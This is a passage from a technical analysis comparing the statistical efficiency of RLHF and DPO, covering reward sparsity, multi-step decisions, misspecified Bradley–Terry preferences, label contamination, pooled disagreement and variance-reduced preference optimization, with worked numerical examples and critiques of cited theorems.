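After the rates are corrected, the difference that remains in Nika and colleagues' comparison is between d_R and d_P. In the first row of the earlier table, RLHF's term falls from 0.032 to 0.01, while DPO's stays at 0.1. In the last row, where the dimensions are equal, both terms are 0.001. So if the reward needs only ten features and the policy class has 100, DPO needs about ten times as many comparisons to reach the same loss, because the other 90 features give it more ways to fit noise in the labels.

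This advantage depends on knowing a small reward class that contains the true reward. If the class is small but wrong, RLHF has approximation error instead. A developer who does know the right ten features could in principle give them to DPO as well, by training only policies of the form

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(ω · φ(x, y)/β),

where φ contains the ten reward features and ω their weights. DPO would then have ten parameters too, and would return the same policy as RLHF. For a language model the normalizing sum makes this impractical, while fitting a small reward model is much easier. Shi and colleagues also point out that a policy class often has to be larger than the reward class just to contain the optimal policy, which increases the number of comparisons DPO needs.

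The size of the effect in language models is hard to estimate, because d_P cannot simply be the number of weights. If it were, d_P/(βn) would be about 200,000 for a policy with 7 billion weights trained on UltraFeedback's 340,000 comparisons at beta 0.1. A bound that large is useless when rewards lie between 0 and 1, yet DPO improves models of this size. Pretraining and early stopping presumably leave far fewer directions in which training moves the policy, but the theorems include no method for counting them. The same problem affects RLHF when a developer trains all of the reward model's weights instead of only the final layer.

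### Decisions that take many steps

Nika and colleagues expect the two dimensions to differ most when an agent makes a series of decisions. They extend the comparison to deterministic Markov decision processes, in which the current state and the chosen action determine the next state. People compare whole trajectories that start from the same state, and the Bradley–Terry model applies to each trajectory's total reward, with later rewards discounted.

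This version replaces a policy's action probabilities with its occupancy measure, the discounted frequency with which the policy visits each state and takes each action there. The KL penalty compares the occupancy measures of the trained and reference policies. DPO's implicit reward for a trajectory is beta times the discounted sum of the log-ratios of the two policies' frequencies.

As in the one-step case, the reward formula contains terms that are hard to compute, now one for each state. Along a deterministic trajectory, each new state's term cancels against part of the previous step, leaving only the starting state's term. Both trajectories start in the same state, so this term cancels when they are compared. If transitions were random, the terms would involve averages over possible next states and would no longer cancel along the path the agent took.

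The bounds have the same form as in the one-step case. RLHF's term is of order √(d_R/n) and DPO's is of order d_M/(βn), where d_M is the number of features in a loglinear model of the occupancy measure. The contrast between d_R and d_M is more informative than RLHF's slower rate, which comes from the same argument as before and is no better evidence of a real difference here.

d_M may be much larger, as in a maze where the only reward is for reaching the exit. One parameter is enough to represent that reward, but the best move depends on where the agent is and how the walls are arranged. In Lemma 7.3, the optimal occupancy measure is proportional to the reference measure times exp(advantage/beta). The advantage measures how much better an action is than the policy's average behavior from that state, including everything that follows. DPO's features therefore have to represent long-run consequences,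 while the reward model only has to represent the reward for each step.

Nika and colleagues infer that RLHF outperforms DPO in such problems. This relies on a judgment about which problems are typical, since they do not prove that d_M must exceed d_R. The extension also assumes that the optimal occupancy measure is loglinear. This assumption is demanding because visits to each state must match the moves into it, and an arbitrary loglinear formula will not usually satisfy that constraint.

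## Does a simple reward need fewer comparisons than the policy it implies?

A simple reward can need fewer comparisons than the policy it implies if the developer knows that the reward is simple and fits it with a method that uses this knowledge. The reward may depend on only a few features of a response, while the policy that maximizes it must also encode how the reference policy tends to continue each partial response. Shi and colleagues prove that this can give RLHF a smaller error than DPO when comparisons are scarce. But the advantage comes from a penalty they add to the reward model, and in their example DPO could use an equivalent penalty.

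### What each token has to anticipate

A reward model scores a finished response, but a language model generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so its probability for the next token has to reflect what is likely to follow.

Let h be a partial response. Its soft value is

W(h) = β log Σ π_ref(y|h) · exp(r(x, y)/β),

where the sum is over all complete responses y that begin with h. For a finished response, W is just the reward. For an empty one, it is β log Z(x), the best possible regularized value for that prompt.

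The reference policy's probability for the rest of a response is its probability for the next token t times its probability for everything after t. Grouping the sum by next token therefore gives a recursion:

W(h) = β log Σ_t π_ref(t|h) · exp(W(h, t)/β).

To get the optimal probability of t, take π_opt's total probability for responses that begin with h and then t, and divide it by the total for responses that begin with h. The result is

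π_opt(t|h) = π_ref(t|h) · exp((W(h, t) − W(h))/β).

At each step, the optimal policy depends on soft values W(h), which combine the reward with the reference policy's future behavior. When beta is large, W(h) is close to the average reward of the reference policy's own completions. As beta approaches zero, W(h) approaches the reward of the best completion the reference policy could produce.

In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) derive the same recursion from reinforcement learning theory. They show that a language model's logits, the raw scores it turns into token probabilities, are always the optimal values for some reward. They also show that DPO with a flexible enough policy can represent any token-by-token reward, up to changes that leave the optimal policy the same. This result does not address how many comparisons DPO needs.

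### From one weight to many

Suppose that a response has two tokens. The first is A, B, C or D and the second is X or Y. The reward is 1 if the second token is X and 0 otherwise, so a single weight describes it completely. The reference policy picks the first token uniformly, but the chance that X follows depends on that choice. At beta 1:

| First token | Reference probability of X next | Soft value | Optimal probability of this first token |
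|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.935 | 0.351 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.709 | 0.280 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.416 | 0.209 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.159 | 0.161 |

The reward doesn't depend on the first token, but the optimal policy treats all four first tokens differently. With 10,000 possible first tokens, the reward would still have one weight, but the policy would have to match 10,000 soft values.

These soft values all follow from the single reward weight and the reference policy, so they contain no extra information about what people want. A reward model needs comparisons only to learn that weight. A DPO policy with a separate parameter for each first token has to learn all of those parameters from comparisons.

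### The dual-token task

Shi and colleagues turn this idea into an estimation problem. A response again has two tokens, a and then b. The first has d features, φ(a), and the pair has features ψ(a, b). With beta set to 1 to keep the formulas short, the true reward is

r(a, b) = s · φ(a) + e₁ · ψ(a, b).

Only k of the d weights in s are nonzero, which makes s sparse. The vector e₁ is (1, 0, …, 0), so the second term is the first feature of the pair.

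The policy multiplies the first token's reference probability by exp(θ₀ · φ(a)) and the second token's by exp(θ₁ · ψ(a, b)), then normalizes each. Shi and colleagues fix θ₁ at e₁ and give it to both methods, so each method has to learn only θ₀, the d weights for the first token.

By the recursion, the soft value after the first token is s · φ(a) + v(a), where

v(a) = log Σ_b π_ref(b|a) · exp(e₁ · ψ(a, b)).

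With these features, v(a) is also a weighted sum, u · φ(a), plus a constant. The reward model therefore has to learn s, which is sparse, while DPO has to learn s + u, which is dense because most of the weights in u are nonzero. For example, if s is (2, 0, 0, 0) and u is (0.3, −0.5, 0.2, 0.4), DPO has to learn (2.3, −0.5, 0.2, 0.4). Shi and colleagues (ICML 2026) call this kind of reward "implicitly sparse".

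### Theorems 10 and 11

Shi and colleagues fit the reward model with an L1-regularized estimator, which maximizes the likelihood minus a penalty proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values. This penalty sets many weights to exactly zero. The bound for this estimator comes from *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (Yao, He and Gastpar, 2025).

Theorem 10 bounds the reward error, measured as the average squared error in reward gaps over the compared pairs. RLHF's error is at most of order √(k log d/n), and DPO's is at least of order d/n. In Theorem 11, RLHF's loss in policy value is at most of order (k log d/n)^(1/4), the square root of its reward bound, and DPO's is again at least of order d/n.

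With d = 10,000, k = 10 and all constants set to 1, the bounds are:

| Comparisons | RLHF reward error, at most | RLHF value loss, at most | DPO, either measure, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 0.068 | 0.26 | 0.5 |
| 48,000 | 0.044 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 1.1 million | 0.0092 | 0.096 | 0.0091 |
| 10 million | 0.0030 | 0.055 | 0.0010 |

At 20,000 comparisons, RLHF's upper bounds are below DPO's lower bound on both measures, so RLHF is provably better if the constants are close to 1. The bounds cross near 48,000 comparisons for policy value and at n = d²/(k log d), about 1.1 million, for reward error.

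Beyond these points, the theorems no longer show which method is better. At 10 million comparisons, RLHF's reward error is at most 0.0030 and DPO's is at least 0.0010, so either method could be better. DPO therefore does not necessarily overtake RLHF where the bounds cross.

The early crossing for policy value also seems to result from the proof method, which takes the square root of the reward error and so treats the value lost as proportional to the typical size of an error in a reward gap. If the proof used the squared-error relationship that Zhao, Ye and colleagues proved, and the data covered the relevant responses, RLHF's bound on value loss would have the same order as its bound on reward error, and the crossing would move from 48,000 to 1.1 million.

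### What the theorems assume

The familiar assumptions are that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the features are known in advance, and that both classes contain their targets. The value bound for RLHF also requires the second stage to find the best policy for the fitted reward.

Theorem 11 also requires comparisons that vary in the directions that matter for the policy's responses. DPO's lower bound instead requires DPO's errors to lie in directions that change the responses it produces, since other errors would not affect its performance.

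Let Σ be the matrix of feature differences that determines Nika and colleagues' coverage constants. Shi and colleagues bound the length of the features by a constant L and also make an assumption about the trace of Σ⁻¹, which is large when the features hardly vary in some directions. The trace of Σ is at most of order L². For any such invertible matrix, the product of the traces of Σ and Σ⁻¹ is at least d², so the trace of Σ⁻¹ is at least of order d²/L². If L stays fixed as d grows, the trace of Σ⁻¹ grows at least as fast as d².

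Lower bounds of order d/n apply only to large enough datasets. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) proves such a bound for ranking d items when n is at least of order the trace of the inverse matrix. With L = 1 and d = 10,000, that would be 100 million comparisons, far beyond the crossing at 1.1 million, so RLHF's guaranteed advantage would end before the lower bound for DPO applied.

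The requirement is needed because a simple guess can already have a small error. Suppose the features vary equally in every direction, L is 1 and the true weight vector has length 1. Guessing that every reward gap is zero then has an average squared error of at most 1/d, or 0.0001, so a lower bound that applies to every estimator cannot be as high as 0.5.

The conflict disappears if L² grows in proportion to d, as it does when each feature difference is typically about 1 in size. L is then about 100 and the required number of comparisons falls to about 10,000, so the example with 20,000 comparisons makes sense. But the constants in Yao and colleagues' upper bounds depend on the largest reward gap that the limits on features and weights allow, and for the Bradley–Terry model these constants grow exponentially with that gap. A consistent version of the result has to limit the reward gaps directly,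 for example by limiting the sum of the absolute weights, so that longer feature vectors do not lead to very large rewards.

### Faster rates for sparse rewards

Yao and colleagues prove two rates for the L1-regularized estimator. Shi and colleagues use the slower one, √(k log d/n), which holds even if the features are strongly correlated. The faster rate is

k log d/n,

and at n = 20,000 it gives 0.0046 instead of 0.068. Since DPO's lower bound also shrinks as 1/n, the two bounds would never cross. Their ratio would be d/(k log d), or about 109, at any number of comparisons for which both hold.

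The faster rate requires a restricted eigenvalue condition. The condition applies to every weight vector concentrated on at most k features, meaning that the absolute weights on all other features add up to at most three times the total on those k. For each such vector, the average squared reward gap it produces on the dataset must be at least half its squared length. Roughly, no small group of features may closely track another. The condition would fail if longer answers always had proportionally more bullet points, because the data could not show whether people liked the length or the bullet points.

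Applied to each feature separately, the condition also requires an average squared difference of at least 0.5. Feature differences must then have a length of at least √(d/2), which is about 71 when d is 10,000. So the faster rate also conflicts with a fixed L, although Yao and colleagues treat L as a constant.

Strong correlations do not rule out the fast rate in principle. Yao and colleagues prove that searching every possible set of k features achieves an error of order k log(d/k)/n under a much weaker condition, and that no method can guarantee a better order. However, this search quickly becomes impractical, since there are about 3 × 10³³ ways to choose 10 features from 10,000. Practical methods can be limited to the slow rate. *Optimal prediction for sparse linear models?* (2015) proves that for some sets of features, a broad family of penalized estimators cannot do better than order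 1/√n, even though a faster rate is possible. That proof covers regression on numerical outcomes, so it doesn't settle the question for comparisons, but it is a reason not to assume the fast rate when features are correlated.

### How much of the gap comes from the penalty?

In the dual-token task, all of it does. The implicit reward of a response is the sum of its two log-ratios. Apart from a constant, the first is θ₀ · φ(a). The second is e₁ · ψ(a, b) − u · φ(a), because normalizing the second token's probabilities subtracts v(a). Together they give

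(θ₀ − u) · φ(a) + e₁ · ψ(a, b).

A reward model with first-token weights w assigns the reward w · φ(a) + e₁ · ψ(a, b). This equals the implicit reward when w = θ₀ − u, so the two reward classes are the same. By the equivalence theorem, RLHF and DPO without penalties return the same policy on every dataset, as long as any limits on the size of the weights also match.

An unpenalized reward model therefore has the same problem as DPO. Shah and colleagues prove that unpenalized maximum likelihood has an error of order d/n in their ranking problem. With 10,000 independently varying features and 20,000 comparisons, there is at least an even chance that some weight vector fits every label perfectly. If one does, the likelihood has no maximum, as with the one-sided labels discussed earlier.

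So a sparse reward does not automatically help RLHF. Developers usually fit reward models without an L1 penalty, and Theorem 10 does not cover those models. Early stopping or pretraining might favor simple rewards in a similar way, but showing this would require a separate argument.

### Could DPO use a penalty of its own?

An ordinary L1 penalty would not suit DPO because it pulls every weight toward zero, and none of the weights in DPO's target in the four-feature example, (2.3, −0.5, 0.2, 0.4), should be zero. Penalizing departures from the reference policy's weights has the same problem, because zero weights represent the reference policy in this notation.

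A better penalty would pull DPO's weights toward u:

λ · Σ_j |θ₀,j − u_j|,

where λ sets its strength. In the example, θ₀ − u is (2, 0, 0, 0), which is as sparse as the reward. With w = θ₀ − u, this is exactly the L1-regularized reward estimator in different notation. DPO would make the same errors as RLHF and return the same policy, and its error would also be at most of order √(k log d/n). Lemma 4 in Shi and colleagues' paper already uses an L1 penalty with a shifted center. The lower bound of d/n therefore applies to DPO when it treats its target as an arbitrary dense vector. It is not a limit on what anyone could learn by fitting the policy directly.

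The shifted penalty is possible here because the second token's weights are known. Anyone who has those weights, the features and the reference policy can calculate u without any comparisons. In the earlier table, however, the unknown weight is the reward for X. The soft values of A and D differ by 0.776 if that weight is 1 and by 1.416 if it is 2, so the right center for DPO's penalty would depend on the reward that DPO is used to learn.

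The calculation also becomes impossible for longer responses. With a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens, a 100-token response has 10³⁹⁶ possible continuations after its first token. RLHF's second stage avoids this sum by sampling responses and adjusting the policy according to their scores, which takes computation but no new labels. The strongest practical case for two stages here is therefore that a developer can assume sparsity in the reward, where it is simple to express, and use the second stage to find what it implies for each token. Yao and colleagues list an extension of their method to DPO as future work.

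In their survey, Liu and colleagues advise that explicit reward modeling can have an advantage when sample efficiency is a primary concern. The dual-token result supports that advice for developers who build a correct simplifying assumption into the reward model, but not for those who train a large reward model without restrictions.

### Are real rewards sparse?

People probably judge many answers by a few broad qualities. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) tested this on seven preference datasets in *What's In My Human Feedback?* For each dataset, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that represented each pair of responses using an average of four features from a learned list of 32. A language model then described each feature in words, such as "refuses user's request".

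The researchers predicted people's choices from these features with logistic regression and compared the result with a reward model fine-tuned from Llama-3.2-3B. On AUC, a measure of ranking accuracy where random guessing scores 0.5, the sparse features averaged 0.672 and the reward model 0.766. By the paper's calculation, the features captured 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing. An earlier version of the work, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, also found that five to ten concepts accounted for much of the preference signal in six datasets.

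These findings make a sparse reward more plausible, but the theorems require a small set of features to reproduce the reward exactly, and these features miss about a third of the signal. If the missing third matters for the policy, a reward model limited to those features has approximation error. Movva and colleagues also filtered out questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding problems. A short list of general qualities may not capture which of two proofs is better, because a single wrong step can decide it.

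Sparsity also depends on the choice of features. If a reward depends on one feature out of 10,000, describing the same responses with random mixtures of those features would usually give it 10,000 nonzero weights, each typically around 0.01 in size. Movva and colleagues learned a convenient list of features from the data, whereas the theorems assume that the developer starts with features in which the reward is already sparse.

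Yao and colleagues test this more directly, using a language model's existing features. They froze Llama-3.2-1B and used human comparisons to train only a final scoring layer with 2,048 weights. The L1 penalty improved accuracy on held-out pairs by at least 3%. When they trained the whole network and penalized only the last layer, the gain was 0.9%.

On one of the two datasets, the estimator kept about 4.5% of the weights (roughly 92) with 800 comparisons and 7.5% (roughly 154) with 3,200. The other dataset gave similar figures. The increase suggests that these counts do not measure a fixed k. The researchers weakened the penalty as the dataset grew, so the estimator could keep more weights, and it might have kept even more with a larger dataset.

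If k were 154, sparsity would help much less than in the example with 10,000 features. Even at the fast rate, d/(k log d) would be about 1.7 instead of 109. At the slow rate, the bounds on reward error would cross at about 3,600 comparisons, so the theorems would guarantee no advantage for RLHF with UltraFeedback's 340,000 comparisons. These figures again set all constants to 1, and they apply only to a frozen network with a trained final layer.

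Yao and colleagues tested reward models but trained no policies, so their experiments cannot show whether a sparse reward leads to better responses than DPO. Even if an explicit reward were more accurate in a language-model experiment like those Shi and colleagues ran, that alone would not show that sparsity was the cause. A direct test would train RLHF with the L1 penalty, RLHF without it, and DPO on the same comparisons. If the dual-token task is a good guide, removing the penalty should eliminate most of RLHF's advantage.

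## What happens when no reward function fits the preferences?

If no reward function reproduces people's preferences, both two-stage RLHF and DPO keep some error, however large their models are. They still return the same policy when RLHF's reward class matches DPO's implicit reward class, so this misspecification alone does not favor either method.

### The triangle condition

Write f(A, B) for the true log-odds that people prefer A to B. Both methods fit a score model, which predicts this as the score of A minus the score of B. These differences cancel around any triangle of responses, so the model can be exactly right only if

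f(A, B) + f(B, C) + f(C, A) = 0

for every three responses. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, call the left-hand side the curl. They also prove the converse: if the curl is zero on every triangle, some score function reproduces the preferences exactly. To find one, pick any response U and score every other response by its log-odds against U. The triangle condition then gives f(A, B) = f(A, U) − f(B, U).

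Cyclic preferences violate the condition that log-odds sum to zero around every cycle. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each with probability 0.6. Each preference has log-odds of 0.405, so their sum around the cycle, called the curl, is 1.216.

Even preferences that rank the options consistently may not fit any reward function. If people prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, each with probability 0.6, the curl is 0.405 + 0.405 − 0.405 = 0.405, but it would be zero if a reward function fit.

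### The loss that no network can remove

The triangle-curl, written I here, is the average squared curl over three responses drawn independently from the distribution that supplies the compared pairs. Wills and colleagues use it to bound the excess loss, which is the average log loss of the best score function in a class minus that of a predictor that knows every preference probability. Theorem 9 states that

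excess loss ≤ (capacity term) + I/24.

The derivation splits the log-odds into score differences and a remainder. Each response's score is its average log-odds against a random response. The differences between these scores are the closest any score model can come to f in squared error, and the average squared remainder is I/3. The logistic loss has a second derivative of at most 1/4, so an error in the log-odds raises the expected loss by at most an eighth of its square, and the remainder contributes at most I/24. The capacity term is an eighth of the average squared error the class makes in matching the score differences, and it is zero if the class can represent those scores.

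With three responses and uniform sampling, the bound compares with the true excess loss as follows:

| Preferences | Curl | Bound, I/24 | Actual excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle, each preference 0.6 | 1.216 | 0.0137 | 0.0134 |
| Consistent ranking, each preference 0.6 | 0.405 | 0.00152 | 0.00146 |
| Cycle, each preference 0.99 | 13.8 | 1.76 | 0.425 |

In the first row, three independent draws are all different with probability 2/9, so I is 2/9 × 1.216² = 0.329. The best score function gives all three responses the same score and predicts 50% on every pair. This adds 0.0201 to the loss whenever the two responses in a pair differ, which happens two-thirds of the time. The last row shows that the bound becomes loose when preferences are nearly unanimous.

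In the consistent-ranking case, the best scores are 0.27, 0 and −0.27. They give a 56.7% probability that a response is preferred to the one ranked just below it, and a 63.3% probability that A is preferred to C. The scores rank the responses correctly even though all of these probabilities are wrong.

Wills and colleagues also prove a lower bound of δ²I/6 on the excess loss, which holds when every true preference probability and every probability the class can predict lie between δ and 1 − δ. For the 0.6 cycle, the bound is about 0.0088 if the class never predicts anything outside 0.4 to 0.6. It weakens as the class allows more extreme predictions, falling to 0.0008 if the network's scores can range from −1 to 1 and to about 10⁻¹⁰ if they can range from −5 to 5. The actual excess loss is 0.0134 in all three cases, so the bound proves that some excess loss is unavoidable but can greatly underestimate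 how much.

Theorem 12 adds the effect of limited data. For scores between −B and B, the fitted policy's excess loss is, with probability at least 1 − α, at most

(capacity term) + I/24 + 8R + 2 log(1 + e^(2B)) · √(log(2/α)/(2n)),

where R measures how well the class can fit random labels. With B = 1, α = 0.05 and 10,000 comparisons, the last term alone is 0.058, about four times the curl term in the 0.6 cycle. With UltraFeedback's 340,000 comparisons it is 0.010. So this guarantee can reveal a structural error of that size only on large datasets.

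The capacity term may also be hard to reduce in practice. For ReLU networks, a standard type, it shrinks like (LN)^(−4s/d), where L and N set the depth and width, s is at most 1 and measures the smoothness of the target, and d is the number of input dimensions. With d = 4,096, s = 1 and LN at a million, this factor is still 0.987. The theorem shows that a large enough network can remove the capacity error, but networks of realistic size may be far too small to do so.

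Excess loss is only loosely related to what the policy does. Wills and colleagues link it to contextual preference accuracy, which is how often the policy raises the preferred response's probability relative to the other response, compared with the reference policy. The shortfall in this accuracy is at most √(2 × excess loss). For the 0.6 cycle, this bound is 0.164, while the actual shortfall is 0.067 for the best-fitting scores, which leave the policy unchanged. In the consistent-ranking case, the shortfall is zero. Wills and colleagues note that high contextual preference accuracy does not guarantee better generated responses.

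### The pair distribution picks the winner

Wills and colleagues present their theorems as results about DPO, but the proofs concern score functions, so the bounds apply equally to RLHF's reward model. In the evenly sampled cycle, an unrestricted reward model gives all three responses equal scores, so RLHF returns the reference policy, as does unrestricted DPO.

RLHF and DPO both return policies that depend on how often people compared each pair, even with no limit on the class. If A–B comparisons are ten times as common as those of either other pair in the cycle, the best-fitting scores are 0.17 for A, 0 for C and −0.17 for B. At beta 0.1 with a uniform reference policy, both methods then return 0.827 for A, 0.147 for C and 0.026 for B. With the same preferences, B gets 0.827 if B–C comparisons are the most common, and C does if C–A comparisons are. In the earlier examples, DPO was sensitive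 to the pair distribution because the policy class was small, but here a larger class does not remove the sensitivity.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, tested this kind of convergence on synthetic data. They altered Bradley–Terry preferences so that no score function fitted them exactly, but kept the best-fitting scores the same. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the learned scores approached the best fit, with their typical error falling from 0.25 to 0.07. The average error in predicted probabilities fell only to 0.066, compared with 0.028 on the unaltered preferences.

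The same paper gives a way to judge whether a dataset is likely to fit the Bradley–Terry model. If the winner and the loser are drawn independently, given the prompt, from a distribution of winners and a distribution of losers, the model holds exactly, and the reward is the log of the ratio between a response's probability as a winner and its probability as a loser. So if a developer takes winners from a strong language model and separately generates losers from a weak one, some reward fits the data perfectly, whatever people think of the answers. Producing the winner by editing the loser breaks the independence. Pukdee and colleagues give this as a warning sign, though dependent pairs can still satisfy Bradley–Terry.

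### Do contaminated labels hurt DPO more?

In the doctoral thesis *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo (2026) claims that the two methods differ when preferences deviate slightly from the Bradley–Terry model. Let γ be the size of the deviation. According to Theorem 3.7, DPO's loss in expected reward is at least proportional to γ, while RLHF's is at most proportional to γ². For small γ, that would be a large advantage for RLHF.

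The argument for DPO uses labels of which a share γ have been replaced by coin flips. The preference probabilities in the data are then

(1 − γ) · σ(true reward gap) + γ/2,

and DPO fits a reward gap that is too small by an amount proportional to γ. This is correct. For RLHF, Guo assumes that the reward class contains a reward within order γ² of the truth, and concludes that a sufficiently large reward model absorbs the first-order error.

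But the reward model learns from the same labels. In the two-response example, the true reward gap is 1 and an unrestricted reward class certainly contains it. With a tenth of the labels replaced by coin flips, people appear to prefer A 70.8% of the time instead of 73.1%, and maximum likelihood picks a gap of 0.885 because that fits better. RLHF and DPO then return the same policy. At beta 1 with a uniform reference policy, each method's errors are:

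| Labels replaced | Fitted reward gap | Average reward lost | Regularized value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.988 | 0.0023 | 0.000014 |
| 10% | 0.885 | 0.0231 | 0.0013 |

With ten times the contamination, each method loses ten times as much average reward, relative to the policy that maximizes regularized value, and about 100 times as much regularized value. The first-order and second-order rates come from scoring the same policy in two ways, as in the earlier comparison of sample sizes.

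Theorem 3.7 therefore also requires that reward training return a reward within order γ² of the true one. A developer who knew γ could achieve this by fitting the contaminated probability formula above instead of the plain logistic one. With clean labels, the plain logistic formula would be enough. DPO could also use the contaminated formula or clean labels, so neither would favor RLHF. RLHF would have an advantage over DPO if its reward class contained the true reward but excluded the distorted one.

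Guo's simulations do show RLHF ahead. With 500 items and the widest reward model, the expected rewards were:

| γ | DPO | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.944 | 0.942 |
| 0.1 | 0.824 | 0.886 |
| 0.2 | 0.734 | 0.841 |

A second-order loss should roughly quadruple when γ doubles, but RLHF's loss rose from 0.056 to 0.101, a factor of 1.8, and DPO's rose by a factor of 1.75. RLHF was less sensitive to contamination than DPO in this simulation, but its loss grew by a similar factor. RLHF's score also depended on the width of the reward model, and was only 0.749 at γ = 0.2 with the narrowest one. A difference between the two classes, or in how well training fitted them, could explain the gap between RLHF and DPO.

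The thesis also claims that any contamination raises the number of comparisons needed to rank n items to the order of n²/γ², ignoring logarithms. This number falls as contamination increases, which cannot be right for a worst case, because an adversary who may corrupt more labels can always corrupt fewer. The claim does not distinguish RLHF from DPO.

This kind of contamination barely changes the triangle-curl. If the true rewards are 2, 1 and 0 and a tenth of the labels are coin flips, the log-odds shrink from 1 to 0.885 for pairs with adjacent rewards and from 2 to 1.679 for the pair with rewards 2 and 0. The curl is only 0.092, so the bound on excess loss is 0.00008 and a score model fits the biased labels almost perfectly.

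### Pooling people who disagree

Majority preferences can form a cycle even when each labeler's own ranking is consistent. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) cites the Condorcet paradox, in which three labelers with different preferences are enough to produce a cycle. If one labeler ranks the responses A, B, C, another B, C, A and the third C, A, B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C and two prefer C to A.

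Milder disagreement also breaks the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose half the annotators follow it with rewards 4, 2 and 0, and the other half choose at random. Each annotator individually satisfies the model. In the pooled data, the log-odds are 0.80 for each neighboring pair, so the model requires 1.60 between the highest and lowest options, but the actual value is 1.05.

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, study how such disagreement interacts with a reward model's features. They split the model's excess loss exactly into two parts. The embedding loss comes from responses that the features do not distinguish, and the agreement cost comes from pooled preferences that no score can reproduce. In their example, three responses form a cycle in which each is preferred to the next with probability 2/3. A single yes-or-no feature leaves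 two of the responses indistinguishable, and adding a second separates all three but exposes the cycle.

With an unrestricted scoring layer, unlimited data and exact optimization, refining the features can never raise the lowest achievable total, because any reward that uses the coarser features is still available with the finer ones. In the example, that total is 0.0378 with either set of features, all of it embedding loss with one feature and all of it agreement cost with two. Dong and colleagues conclude instead that richer features involve a trade-off and that an intermediate number can be best. In their experiments on synthetic data and on real preferences, including joke ratings and sushi rankings, they often found the lowest loss at an intermediate size. Those minima must have another cause, such as limits on the fitted rewards or imperfect training.

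An appendix extends the result to DPO, but the constant of 8 in its lower bound is wrong. The bound's embedding term is 8 times a squared error, compared with 2 times for an explicit reward model, which would give DPO a higher lower bound. In the one-feature example, the true probability is 2/3 and the features allow only 1/2, so the DPO bound would require a loss of at least 0.222 on that pair, but the actual loss is 0.057. With a constant of 2, the bounds for the two methods have the same form.

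A low excess loss would not show whether pooling serves people well. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) use the average utility across users in place of the missing true reward. Each user's choices follow a Bradley–Terry model with that user's own utilities, which lie between 0 and 1. The log-odds that a user prefers one response to another are b times the difference in their utilities. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio, over populations of users, of the best achievable average utility to the average utility of the policy the method returns.

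Average utility and pooled preferences can rank two responses differently. Let b be 5. For 70% of users, A is worth 0.4 and B is worth 0.6. For the other 30%, A is worth 1 and B is worth 0. The average utility is 0.58 for A and 0.42 for B, but users pick B in 51.4% of comparisons. The minority feels five times as strongly, but a comparison records only which response someone chose. RLHF and DPO both move towards B. Because there are only two responses, a score model fits these preferences perfectly and the triangle-curl is zero.

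Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below about b/2 if each user gives one comparison. At b = 5 their exact bound is 2.53, which means that some populations would get less than 40% of the best possible average utility. RLHF can do worse:

- With no limit on departures from the reference policy, its distortion is at least about b.
- With a limit on the KL divergence, it can grow exponentially in b.
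- If the two responses in a pair are not independent draws, no function of b bounds it.

DPO has the same distortion in this analysis because the policy class is unrestricted. Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy that no other permitted policy beats in head-to-head comparisons, has a distortion of about b/2 in all of these settings. On this evidence, when users disagree, using a method that does not fit a single reward matters more than the choice between RLHF and DPO.

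### Irrelevant alternatives

A score model also restricts how people's choices can change when options are added. *RLHF and IIA* (2023) illustrates this with the messages "dog", "cat" and "feline". Suppose people are evenly split between "dog" and "cat". Since "feline" is just another word for "cat", adding it should not make anyone less likely to choose "dog". But if all three have the same score, the standard extension of the Bradley–Terry model to three options cuts the share of "dog" from a half to a third. The model assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), which means that the ratio between two options' shares never depends on what else is available. With equal scores and a uniform reference policy, RLHF and DPO would both produce "cat" or "feline" two-thirds of the time. The pairwise preferences are all 50%, so the triangle-curl is again zero.

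In voting theory, the same name refers to a different requirement: adding an option should not change which of two existing options wins. Fitted scores can violate this requirement. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) reports a simulation in which an RLHF policy chose the majority's favorite of two options almost every time. Adding a third option made the policy switch almost entirely to the other original option. The maximal lottery, a voting rule that corresponds to Nash learning without a KL limit, kept nearly all its probability on the majority's favorite.

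DPO can reverse in the same way, even when the preferences contain no cycle. Suppose people prefer B to A 60% of the time, A to C 95% of the time and B to C 55% of the time, so B beats both other responses. If people compare only A with B, both RLHF and DPO favor B. If they compare all three pairs equally often, A's large margin over C raises A's score, and the fitted model predicts that people prefer A to B 57% of the time. At beta 0.1 with a uniform reference policy, an unrestricted RLHF or DPO policy then gives response A about 95% of the time.

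### Using a known reference policy

A developer who keeps the Bradley–Terry model despite these problems can still reduce its estimation error. When the model is wrong, the best fit is a compromise between pairs, so the estimate varies with which pairs happen to be in the dataset. Variance-reduced preference optimization (VRPO), introduced in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), removes much of this variation when the responses come from a known reference policy. It works with either RLHF's reward model or DPO.

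VRPO first trains an auxiliary model of preferences, which can be more flexible than a score model and can represent cycles. It then trains the main model on

(loss on the real labels) − (expected loss on the same pairs, with labels from the auxiliary model) + (expected loss on new pairs from the reference policy, with labels from the auxiliary model).

If the reference policy is right, the last two terms have the same average, so they cancel with unlimited data even if the auxiliary model is poor. VRPO therefore has the same best fit as the ordinary loss in that limit. In a finite dataset, the two terms correct for pairs that happen to be over- or underrepresented.

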